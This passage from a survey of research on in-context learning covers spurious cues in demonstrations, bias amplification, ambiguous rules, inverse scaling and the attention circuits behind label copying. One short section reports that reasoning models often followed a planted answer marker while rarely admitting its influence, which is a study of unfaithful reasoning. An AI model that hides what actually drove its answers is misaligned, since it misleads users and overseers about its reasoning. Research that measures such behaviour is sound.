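A prompt with the trigger in one positive and one negative demonstration would help separate the two explanations. The trigger would carry no information about the label, so it should not affect a model that only learns correlations from the demonstrations. If accuracy still fell, the string itself would be responsible. The published controls do not include this case.

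Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that a single demonstration with a corrupted rule also substantially lowered performance on tasks where the model has to infer a pattern. They link part of the damage to attention heads that favour certain positions in the prompt. However, unlike a lone trigger, their corrupted demonstration contradicts the other demonstrations.

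### Cues that could arise by accident

In users' prompts, writing style is a more likely spurious cue than the sentence "This is a shortcut" at the end of every positive example. The examples of each class might come from different writers, for instance. Tang and colleagues used Shakespearean and biblical English as triggers, and both noticeably lowered accuracy in the anti-shortcut test. Style has no single token for the model to match, so these drops are harder to explain as a reaction to one salient string.

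Length is an even more ordinary cue. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, made length predict the label without editing any text. They took half of their 16 demonstrations from the longest inputs of one class and half from the shortest inputs of the other. They then sorted the test inputs into six equal groups by length and measured accuracy for each class separately.

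Suppose the positive demonstrations are short and the negative ones long. A model with a length bias should do well on short positive and long negative inputs, and poorly on long positive and short negative ones. Schoch and Ji found this pattern in five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Mistral. They used seven two-class datasets, with randomly chosen demonstrations as the baseline. A difference of about three words in average length between the classes was enough to produce a bias on one dataset, and larger differences strengthened it.

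Model size had no consistent effect. Schoch and Ji tested OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and the bias grew with size in some cases and shrank in others. They expect their findings to extend to larger models but did not test any.

The number of demonstrations mattered more. The bias usually appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew as the number rose to 32. It grew even though the difference in length narrowed, since a larger sample has to include less extreme inputs. Tang and colleagues had found the opposite for the planted sentence, with the largest losses at two or four demonstrations and smaller ones at eight.

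The two cues probably require different kinds of learning. A model can match a repeated sentence after seeing it once, but it has to compare several examples to learn that one class tends to be longer. If a model is learning a correlation, its bias should build up over many demonstrations. More examples of real reviews may also help a model recognize the task, which would weaken the effect of a cue it had already noticed.

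### Can demonstrations undo a bias?

Schoch and Ji also gave two models a length bias by fine-tuning them on 200 examples, then tried to correct it with 16 demonstrations. Randomly chosen demonstrations, in which length and label were unrelated, counteracted the bias. Demonstrations with the opposite relationship overcorrected. For example, a model fine-tuned to associate short inputs with the positive label associated long inputs with it instead when the prompt contained long positive examples.

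Counterexamples can override a bias stored in the weights, but a prompt made up entirely of counterexamples is biased in the opposite direction. Random sampling works only if the cue is uncorrelated with the label in the pool of examples. If positive reviews are shorter in a dataset, a random sample will reproduce the difference.

Some shortcuts are present before a model sees any demonstrations. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call these instinctive shortcuts, and call those that come from a prompt acquired shortcuts. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, studied one instinctive shortcut, reliance on overlapping words, with HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The judges supported the manager and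 the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers supported the manager", but a model that relies on overlapping words will predict that it does. The shortcut shows up as higher accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implies the second than on pairs where it doesn't.

Without demonstrations, the language model T5-XXL scored 69.5% and showed no such gap. Its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5-XXL, scored 72.6% overall but did 55 points worse on the pairs where the implication fails. Sun and colleagues conclude that models acquire this shortcut during instruction tuning or later training on human feedback.

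ChatGPT had a gap of 26 points without demonstrations. Sun and colleagues found that more demonstrations helped only if the prompt no longer gave the model a familiar task with familiar labels:

| Prompt | Gap with 8 demonstrations | Gap with 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Task description, labels "Yes" and "No" | 23.3 points | 24.8 points |
| No task description, labels "Yes" and "No" | 29.4 points | 2.4 points |
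| No task description, labels "A4" and "B6" | 6.0 points | 0.5 points |

Accuracy with 64 demonstrations was 76% to 77% for all three prompts. Every pair in HANS has overlapping words, so the demonstrations included counterexamples where overlap did not mean implication, much like the inputs of mixed length in Schoch and Ji's experiment. But a general preference for "Yes" could also have caused the gap. Because no pair lacks overlap, that preference would produce the same result as reliance on overlap, and arbitrary labels would remove it too.

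### Gender and race

Names and pronouns are irrelevant to many tasks, but models learn associations with them in pretraining. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether demonstrations strengthen these associations. They filled a "[person] feels [emotion]" template with names and pronouns that suggest a gender or race, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the sentences to sound more natural. The models had to decide whether the person felt anger, fear, joy or sadness.

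Without demonstrations, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With demonstrations, it recognised sadness in 88% of the sentences about women and 42% of those about men. It labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men as fear, compared with 8% of those about women.

This was an extreme case, which Guo and colleagues chose because OPT-6.7B had the largest swings of the models in their main comparison. Over different random sets of demonstrations, the model's largest gender gap in recognising any one emotion averaged 18 points and reached 47. The gap in overall accuracy averaged 4 points and reached 13. Some of these differences may be noise, because if the 200 held-out sentences were spread evenly, there were only about 25 for each emotion and gender, and a single sentence would move a score by 4 points.

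Guo and colleagues compared prompts with and without demonstrations in seven models, up to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Adding demonstrations tended to raise the worst-case bias but often did not raise the average. This would be expected if demonstrations mainly add variation, reducing bias in some prompts and increasing it in others. The worst case matters because a user typically writes one prompt and keeps it. High accuracy does not rule out high bias, since some sets of demonstrations produced both.

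The demonstrations were not designed to link gender with emotion, so it is unclear how the bias arose. A random sample may happen to include more sad women than sad men, or any emotional examples may bring out a stereotype the model already has. Balancing the genders in the demonstrations reduced OPT-6.7B's worst gap from 47 to 33 points, but its average gap only from 18 to 17. Uneven numbers of men and women seem to explain some of the extreme cases but little of the average gap. In the medical-image experiments described earlier, where the researchers controlled how often each group had a disease in the prompt, predictions followed those rates much more directly.

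Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, found that when models wrote synthetic rows for a table, statistical biases in the example rows carried over into the new ones. A model later trained on the synthetic table would inherit those biases.

### Later evidence on scale

Song and colleagues state that larger models are more prone to shortcuts and cite five studies, one of which is by Tang and colleagues. The other four concern different effects: how often numbers occur in pretraining text, how models answer multiple-choice questions with the question removed, shortcuts in sentence-inference problems, and bias toward an answer letter that recurs in the demonstrations. These four may show that increasing scale does not remove several kinds of bias, but they do not replicate Tang and colleagues' finding about planted triggers.

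The survey's explanation for the trend draws on Pan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn new mappings from demonstrations more readily. Whether they then learn the planted cue or the intended task would depend on how well each feature predicts the label and how easily the models can detect it.

Some evidence that models pick up spurious features comes from outside language. *Entangled by Design* (2026) studies models that predict a value from example rows in a table, including TabPFN, a transformer trained for this purpose. For a simple linear learner, the paper proves that reliance on a spurious feature is proportional to that feature's correlation with the label divided by the causal feature's correlation with the label. The same ratio closely predicted TabPFN's behaviour. When the spurious correlation was strong, both more examples and a more expressive model increased the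 reliance. Greater capacity thus made the model follow the examples more closely, whether or not they were misleading. Swapping the spurious part between example rows from different sources, so that it no longer predicted the label, removed nearly all of TabPFN's reliance on it. These results may not carry over to language models, because tables of numbers have no counterpart to what a language model already knows about, for example, film reviews.

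Planted-cue tests on newer language models mostly use a black square. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, began the prompt with easy multiple-choice questions that had a square next to each correct option. The last question was harder and had the square next to an option that could be wrong. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview, which all reason at length before they answer. Across the seven types of cue tested, a cue typically switched 10% to 30% of these models' answers, compared with 1% to 5% from ordinary instability. When the square changed an answer, the models acknowledged its influence in only 17% to 35% of cases.

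Unlike a stray word, the square looks like a mark that someone has put next to the right answer, and some models interpreted it that way. In one response, Gemini worked out that A was correct but chose the marked option because it concluded that the user wanted it to follow the pattern. A model that does this has considered the question but inferred a different task from the demonstrations. Its choice would have been right if the squares had come from a real answer key.

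Researchers still used the squares in 2026, mainly to evaluate training methods meant to make models ignore cues. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) includes them among six kinds of bias. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) includes them among five cues that were absent from training. But it tests only Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, and averages the results over the five cues, so it doesn't show the effect of the squares alone.

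There appears to be no published anti-shortcut test of the largest models released in 2026. A convincing test of scale would use several sizes of one current model family on a task that all of them do almost perfectly without the cue. It would also vary how often the cue agrees with the label, since this should affect a model that learns correlations but not one that reacts to a conspicuous string.

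## When the examples fit two rules, which one does the model learn?

Si and colleagues tested which feature GPT-3 uses by default when a prompt is underspecified, as in the earlier example of film and restaurant reviews whose labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. A user could reasonably want either rule in such a prompt. A planted trigger also makes the examples fit two rules, but nobody wants a classifier that only detects a trigger word such as "water".

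### Measuring the preference

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in random order, eight per label, with the bare field names "Input" and "Label". The two features agreed on all 16 demonstrations and disagreed on all 1,200 test items, which in this example would be positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. If *f*(*x*) is the model's label for a text and *h*(*x*) is the label that a feature would give it, the model's score on that feature is

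accuracy on h = (test items where f(x) = h(x)) / (all test items)

A model whose labels match sentiment on 900 of the items must match topic on the other 300, so it scores 75% on sentiment and 25% on topic. A score near 50% is hard to interpret, because a model could get it by guessing or by using each feature half the time.

Si and colleagues tested two GPT-3 models, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table shows how often each model followed the standard feature (the one the dataset's labels record) when a rival feature pointed to a different label. Each range spans the results for the different rival features.

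| Standard feature | Rival features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Source (film or restaurant site), length, final punctuation, the word "food" or "nice", words in capitals | 56% to 98% | 92% to 99% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, words in capitals | 32% to 53% | 42% to 51% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre, shared words, relative length, negation | 12% to 58% | 61% to 73% |
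| Answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | Question word, shared words, comparison wording, passage length | 34% to 41% | 68% to 80% |

Both models relied far more on sentiment than on surface features such as punctuation. Source was the only other feature with a comparable influence, and davinci split almost evenly between it and sentiment. On the two tasks with pairs of texts, davinci tended to use the alternative features, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the standard one. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002, the newer model, to similar tasks.

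Another likely reason is that some models can barely judge whether one sentence follows from another, so they use something else, such as genre. When half of the demonstrations showed that the label depended on whether one sentence followed from the other, davinci still scored only 53% on that feature, compared with 78% for text-davinci-002.

### What changes the preference

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature or the other, making one change to the prompt at a time:

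- **Label words.** Words that name the feature, such as "positive" and "negative" or "short" and "long", replaced "0" and "1".
- **Instruction.** A description at the top of the prompt told the model which feature to use.
- **Explanations.** Each demonstration gained a fixed sentence giving the reason for its label, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark.
- **Counterexamples.** Half of the demonstrations became items on which the features disagree, labelled according to the intended one.

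The first row of the next table gives the average score on the intended feature with no help, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The figures for the standard feature exclude sentiment, which had little room to improve.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, towards standard | text-davinci-002, towards standard | davinci, towards rival | text-davinci-002, towards rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
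| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Counterexamples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions did almost nothing for the base model and could backfire. Telling davinci to sort reviews by source lowered its score on source from 44% to 22%. For text-davinci-002 every change helped on average, but the average hides large differences between features. This is how often it followed a rival feature instead of sentiment when Si and colleagues steered it that way:

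| Rival to sentiment | No help | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Eight counterexamples switched the model almost completely from sentiment to source, but eight favouring punctuation had practically no effect. For the ideal learner in the earlier film review example, each counterexample multiplies the odds of the rule it supports by nine, so eight multiply them by 9⁸, or about 43 million. Text-davinci-002 either had an enormous prior against punctuation or, more plausibly, never had punctuation among its candidate rules. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that models have trouble recognising shared words.

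Some of the hints were also poor. The label words for punctuation were "other" and "period", and the instruction for length was to decide whether a review was longer than 40 words, but "1" was the label for the shorter ones. The 49.5% for explanations may just reflect guessing.

When the model can detect both features, informative examples do help. In 2026 Tong and colleagues compared ambiguous demonstrations with identifying ones on two completion tasks, matching countries to sports and companies to people such as their founders. Each comparison used the same template, test questions and number of examples. Identifying examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and their advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

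Si and colleagues reach no conclusion about how the preferences arise. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason to look for the cause in pretraining. They assume that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden tasks, and prove that a model can learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt, mostly by identifying the right one. On that account, the model should favour rules that were common in the mixture, such as labelling reviews by sentiment, over rare ones, such as labelling them by their last punctuation mark.

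### Was a bet good because it won?

A prompt can also lead a model to a rule that contradicts the prompt's own wording. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of the 11 winning tasks, hindsight neglect, each of the ten demonstrations describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the person made the right decision. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is its average result over many repetitions. But in all ten demonstrations the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so the rule "a bet was good if it won" also fits.

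In one test question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5 dollars. He plays and earns 5 dollars. The expected value is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −47 + 0.30 = −46.70 dollars

David made a bad decision and got lucky, so the correct answer is "N", but the outcome rule gives "Y". The two rules disagree on every test question, so a model that always follows the outcome rule scores 0%. A model that guesses scores 50%. Human annotators agreed with the official answer on every question they checked.

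The smallest models scored about 50%. Accuracy fell below that once training used roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, and the decline was strong in the models from DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the task on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. They also put a second complete prompt, with its answer, before the first, so that the model saw one solved bet whose outcome and expected value disagreed. In a third version, they added written reasoning to the solved bet.

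| Prompt | PaLM 1B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| With one solved counterexample | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| With the counterexample and its reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports the same pattern in other models. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

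The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 20%, which is worse than guessing, because it followed the outcome on four questions out of five. To do that, it must have read who won and connected that with the answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that as models grow, they first become able to do the easier "distractor" task, and that only larger models can ignore it and do the intended one. They call this explanation speculative, and they did not measure the two abilities separately. The counterexample results fit it fairly well, since one solved bet raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by 16 points but did not help the 8-billion-parameter one.

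However, the model could have learned the outcome rule from ordinary text rather than from the demonstrations, since people often judge decisions by their results. Running the same questions without demonstrations would show how much the ten misleading examples increase the model's use of this rule.

The reversal shows that a decline between small and medium-sized models does not reliably predict how larger ones will perform. It is weaker evidence that large models have stopped using spurious cues. A capable reader can infer the task from the wording of the question "Did David make the right decision?", and McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models recover because they do the same and rely less on the particular examples. Si and colleagues' basic prompts had no such wording.

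Results differed on other tasks. In another prize-winner, repetitive algebra, nine of the demonstrations have the answer 39, the last has the answer 35, and the correct answer to the test question is 39. PaLM improved steadily as model size increased, from 22% to 91%, while GPT-3 and Anthropic's models got worse because they copied the last answer more often. A small model could do well by copying the most common answer without doing any algebra. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on this task but scored below chance on one that asked for a new ending to a famous quotation.

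*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini) mostly do as well or better on the prize tasks when they reason for longer. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports a decline in forecasting performance as models become more capable, which has not reversed in frontier models. It attributes the decline to overcommitment, not distraction, so the explanation for hindsight neglect would not apply.

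### Does the rule survive a change of inputs?

Si and colleagues' experiments and the hindsight neglect task each test for a wrong rule identified in advance. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) instead gives models demonstrations of one kind of input and tests them on increasingly different kinds. A model that has learned the intended rule should stay accurate as the inputs change, while one whose rule fits only the demonstrated inputs should become less accurate.

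The nine tasks use artificial strings, graphs and mazes, so that knowledge from pretraining gives little help. Eight need a yes-or-no answer:

- whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros;
- whether a string contains "abcabb";
- whether the second half of a string is the first half reversed;
- whether a series of operations on a stack of symbols gives a stated result;
- whether a path visits every point of a graph once;
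- whether some moves connect two parts of a path through a maze;
- whether some moves solve a whole maze;
- whether a vending machine's final balance is correct.

In the ninth, the model has to work out the balance itself. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 with up to 100 demonstrations.

A program generated the inputs from a set of probabilities. One test set used the same probabilities as the demonstrations, and in four others the largest difference from those probabilities was 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that followed the right rule exactly should score 95%.

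The models averaged 94% accuracy on the "abcabb" task with the best prompt, but reached only 61% on reversed strings. Most tasks needed 50 to 100 demonstrations for the best result. Accuracy declined as the test inputs became less like the demonstrated ones. The average slope was about −0.5 for ordinary prompts and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, and GPT-4o's slope with chain of thought was −2.7. If one unit is a step from one test set to the next, accuracy fell by about 2, 6 and 11 points over the whole range. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a weak form of learning that relies too heavily on spurious features of the demonstrated inputs.

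A wrong rule is only one possible cause of the decline. The test inputs often became longer as well as different. In the reversal task, which had the steepest decline, the average string grew from 86 characters to 567. Even a person who knows the rule will make more mistakes on a string almost seven times as long. The even-zeros task is a cleaner test because its strings stayed at 17 or 18 characters. Conventional methods such as decision trees also got worse on shifted inputs in every task where de Wynter tried them except even-zeros, so the weakness is not limited to language models.

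De Wynter's evidence for spurious features includes a control with random labels, in which accuracy declined less. But random labels leave nothing to learn, so accuracy should stay near chance on every test set whatever the model does.

In another control, de Wynter replaced the task description with random words and kept the demonstrations. With enough examples, the models still averaged 80% on even zeros and 92% on "abcabb", about the same as with the best normal prompts. On graph paths they reached 68%, compared with 89% for the best normal prompts. Random words cannot describe a rule, so the models must have taken it from the examples. It is still unknown whether they learned the intended rule or a close substitute. In the reversed-string task, for example, a model might compare only the outermost symbols. Testing it on strings that match at the ends but not in the middle would reveal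 this.

These are artificial tasks and older models, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which would probably do better.

### Can a preference between two rules be an error?

McKenzie and colleagues treat the outcome rule as a mistake. They warn of "goal misgeneralization", in which a model competently performs a task that fits the examples but is not the one the user meant. In their view, a model should choose the rule that people reading the prompt would think was intended, and annotators can establish which rule that is. The contest needed this standard because otherwise anyone could make larger models look worse by swapping the "True" and "False" labels on easy questions and calling the result correct.

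Si and colleagues are more cautious, and point out that a user could have intended either feature. Because the examples fit both, a model that uses sentiment when the user wanted topic has chosen the wrong feature without contradicting the examples.

How costly the guess is depends on who writes such prompts. Let *q* be the share of users who want sentiment and *s* the model's score on sentiment. On items where the features disagree, the average user gets an accuracy of

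q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

With source as the rival, text-davinci-002 has *s* = 0.924. If 90% of users want sentiment, average accuracy across all users is 84%. If only 10% want it, the average is 16%. If users are evenly divided, the average is 50% for any value of *s*, so no preference is better than another. The demonstrations do not determine *q*, the share of users who want sentiment, but a model could have learned it from people's writing. A model's preference can therefore suit its users well or badly even when the demonstrations fit both rules.

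Hindsight neglect is easier to judge because the question in the prompt is about the decision, and the annotators all read it the same way. Si and colleagues did not ask people how they would read the bare prompts. Most people would probably guess sentiment over punctuation, but it is less obvious whether they would guess sentiment over topic. In both experiments, the model also had to choose between two labels, though the most useful reply to an ambiguous prompt may be a question.

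The two views agree once the prompt contains evidence for one rule over the other. It is sensible to prefer sentiment to punctuation at first, but text-davinci-002 was wrong to keep labelling 98% of the test reviews by sentiment after eight demonstrations that contradicted sentiment and fit punctuation.

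## What happens inside the model, and why does size matter?

A model's answers alone can't show how it arrived at them, so researchers alter one part of its internal calculation and measure how much the answer changes. Andrew Gao and William Gao (2026) give the most detailed account of this kind in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which traces how three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use up to twelve demonstrations to label short texts.

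### Looking up a label

A transformer processes text in layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers kept at every token, called the residual stream. Some additions come from feed-forward layers (MLPs), which work on one token at a time, and the rest come from attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector at one token and compares it with a key vector at each earlier token. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then copies in a weighted mix of the values stored at those tokens.

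Gao and Gao measure answers by the margin described earlier, which is positive when the model favours the label that fits the demonstrations. The margin is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit used for the log-odds in the earlier examples. Each nat multiplies the odds by 2.72, so a margin of 2 nats means odds of about 7 to 1.

Consider a prompt with invented label words:

- Subpar acting -> bar
- Beautiful film -> foo
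- A waste of two hours -> bar
- Moving and funny -> foo
- Dull from start to finish ->

In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the model gets from this prompt to "bar" roughly as follows:

1. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers look back from each label to the text before it and add that text's class to the residual stream at the label. The first "bar" now carries its own identity and the information that a negative text preceded it.
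2. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of "Dull from start to finish" at the final arrow.
3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers match that class against the classes stored at the labels. They attend to the two "bar" tokens and copy the label's identity to the arrow.
4. Copier heads in the last six layers, together with the late MLPs, turn this into a high probability for "bar".

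Gao and Gao tested the steps by copying activations from one prompt into another. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt moved the margin by 7.18 nats, and the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of that change. Replacing one demonstration's text with one of the opposite class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, mainly through the keys, while replacing it with a different text of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The label token therefore passes on the text's class and little else.

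No single reader head matters much. Disabling the most important one worsened performance by 0.09 nats, while disabling twenty together worsened it by 0.74. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

The lookup works even when the class has no meaning. In some of the prompts, every text labelled "quil" consisted of invented words ending in "-om", and every text labelled "zorp" consisted of words ending in "-ak". The same parts of the model handled these endings and natural classes, such as animals versus food or good versus bad experiences. The mechanism therefore does not distinguish a concept the user has in mind from a surface pattern that happens to go with the label.

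The models could not use some patterns, such as the third letter of a word or whether a count is odd or even, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. They had no simple internal representation of these features at the arrow. When Gao and Gao wrote a class signal into the label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. A similar lack of representation could explain why eight counterexamples failed to make text-davinci-002 sort reviews by their punctuation, but outside researchers cannot check because OpenAI has not released that model's weights.

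### The gate and the brakes

Most text contains no demonstrations, and a model that always copied an earlier label would usually be wrong. In Qwen3-4B, sixteen heads in the early layers detect labels that have already appeared, and later heads combine their output into a gate signal at the final arrow. When no label repeats, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, their default target. One strong reader head put 91% of its attention there when all the labels were different. Adding the gate signal artificially cut this to 37%.

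The share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is

m = n·e^L / ( n·e^L + (N − n) + c + e^S )

Here *n* of the *N* labels match the query's class, *L* is the strength of a match, *S* is how strongly the first token attracts attention, and *c* covers the rest of the prompt. Suppose two of four labels match, with invented values of *L* = 2, *S* = 3 and *c* = 1. The matching labels get 39% of the attention. If the gate lowers *S* by 2 nats, their share rises to 72%.

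The gate makes repetition important. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six.

Gao and Gao also trained very small transformers from scratch to see when a gate develops. The gate appeared only when the training data penalised copying a label from prompts without repeats. It is thus a learned response to a surface feature, so a repeated label can open it whether or not the labels follow the rule the user intended.

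Readers also favour recent demonstrations. The strength of a match rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last. Twenty-four "brake" heads counteract this by lowering the probability of the most recent label. Disabling them made the model favour whichever label came last, but it also nearly tripled the margin, adding 1.39 nats. Disabling 24 random heads added only 0.22. The brake heads therefore make the model less dependent on order but also weaken its correct answers.

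The correction works only on average. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. This would fit the newer models described earlier, whose accuracy is fairly steady across orders while many individual answers change.

Gao and Gao tested how much of the computation these parts cover. They kept 189 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 attention heads at the final arrow, along with the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on a similar prompt. The margin with invented labels rose by 0.89 nats, whereas keeping a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.64 nats. Because the test left the earlier tokens untouched, it is stronger evidence for the account of how the model reads the stored labels than for the account of how it stores them.

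The evidence for other links is weaker. In Qwen3-4B, only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect passed through the readers as the account describes. In SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the repeat detectors had the expected effect on the gate signal but not on the answers. The attention formula also failed on longer prompts, predicting too much attention to the matching labels with eighteen demonstrations when its constants were fitted on twelve. One reader gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, so adding examples mostly spread the same attention over more labels. This may be one reason why evidence in Llama-3.1-8B grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations, as Bigelow and colleagues found.

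### Links between repeated tokens

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. Gao and Gao describe their readers as induction heads that match a class instead of an exact token. Exact matches also have a strong effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt raised the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

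Yan and colleagues then built sequences of random tokens, keeping two fixed and replacing the others in every repeat. If the fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repeats. If other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance. Any two tokens that keep appearing together can therefore become linked, even if the link means nothing. When the researchers stopped each token from attending to the one just before it, the effect on adjacent tokens shrank by a factor of ten.

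Pretraining rewards models for predicting repetition. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Larger LLaMA and OPT models formed stronger links between tokens than smaller ones did, especially when the tokens were not adjacent.

Yan and colleagues tested a spurious link in a real task, using LLaMA-65B on 1,140 MMLU questions. They added a polite phrase such as "Please kindly provide your answer." to every demonstration whose answer was D and to all the test questions. The table shows accuracy with and without the phrase.

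| Demonstrations | D questions, no phrase | D questions, phrase | Other questions, no phrase | Other questions, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3% | 49.5% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 59.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 61.6% | 64.4% | 63.5% |

The phrase shifted answers towards D by only a few points, and adding demonstrations did not increase the shift. In a balanced set, about a quarter of demonstrations have the answer D, so a prompt with five would contain the phrase only once or twice. Unlike random tokens, the questions also give the model a basis for answering other than the link between the phrase and D.

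Repeating the answer had a larger effect. When all five demonstrations had the answer D, accuracy on D questions rose to 77.2% and accuracy on the others fell to 58.1%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the direct link between "Answer:" and "D". If they are right, majority-label bias is partly an effect of repetition.

The same links are also useful. When Yan and colleagues replaced the questions and options in the demonstrations with random tokens, the model still replied only with the letters A to D. It had learned the answer format from the repeated option letters and the word "Answer:".

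### Heads that copy false labels

A lookup copies the labels in the prompt whether they are right or wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models up to 40 demonstrations in which every class had a consistently wrong label, and scored the models' answers against the true labels. They used the logit lens to track how each answer formed across layers. This method converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last.

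In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations had correct or false labels. The two accuracies diverged at a "critical layer", which for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lay between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy with false labels fell. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, because stopping the calculation early gives more correct answers.

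To find the components responsible, they removed parts of the later layers. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Removed after layer 16 | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

The late attention heads account for nearly all the damage in GPT-J. The effect was much weaker in two other models. Removing the late layers raised accuracy with false labels by about 3 points in GPT2-XL and 1 point in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

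Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that attend to and copy the labels of earlier examples from the query's class. Removing five of these "false induction heads", about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9% and had almost no effect on prompts with correct labels.

These heads do the same job as Gao and Gao's readers, so they may not specialize in false information, even though the selective result suggests it. A simpler explanation uses the earlier split of the margin into *R*, from the demonstrations, and *P*, from the meaning of the label words. In Qwen3-4B, removing heads worth 1 nat of *R* would cut the margin from 5.40 to 4.40 with ordinary labels and from 0.35 to −0.65 with flipped ones. The model would still give the same answer with ordinary labels, but with flipped labels it would revert to the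 usual meaning of the words. General-purpose copying heads could therefore produce the same asymmetry. Removing them would also stop a model from following a user who wanted the labels reversed.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a related process in addition problems where every answer is off by one. The models worked in two steps, using the result of the first to infer the second, which was the off-by-one change to the answer. The paper identified two more groups of heads that help process false demonstrations, and one group attends to the preceding token.

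### One wrong demonstration among several

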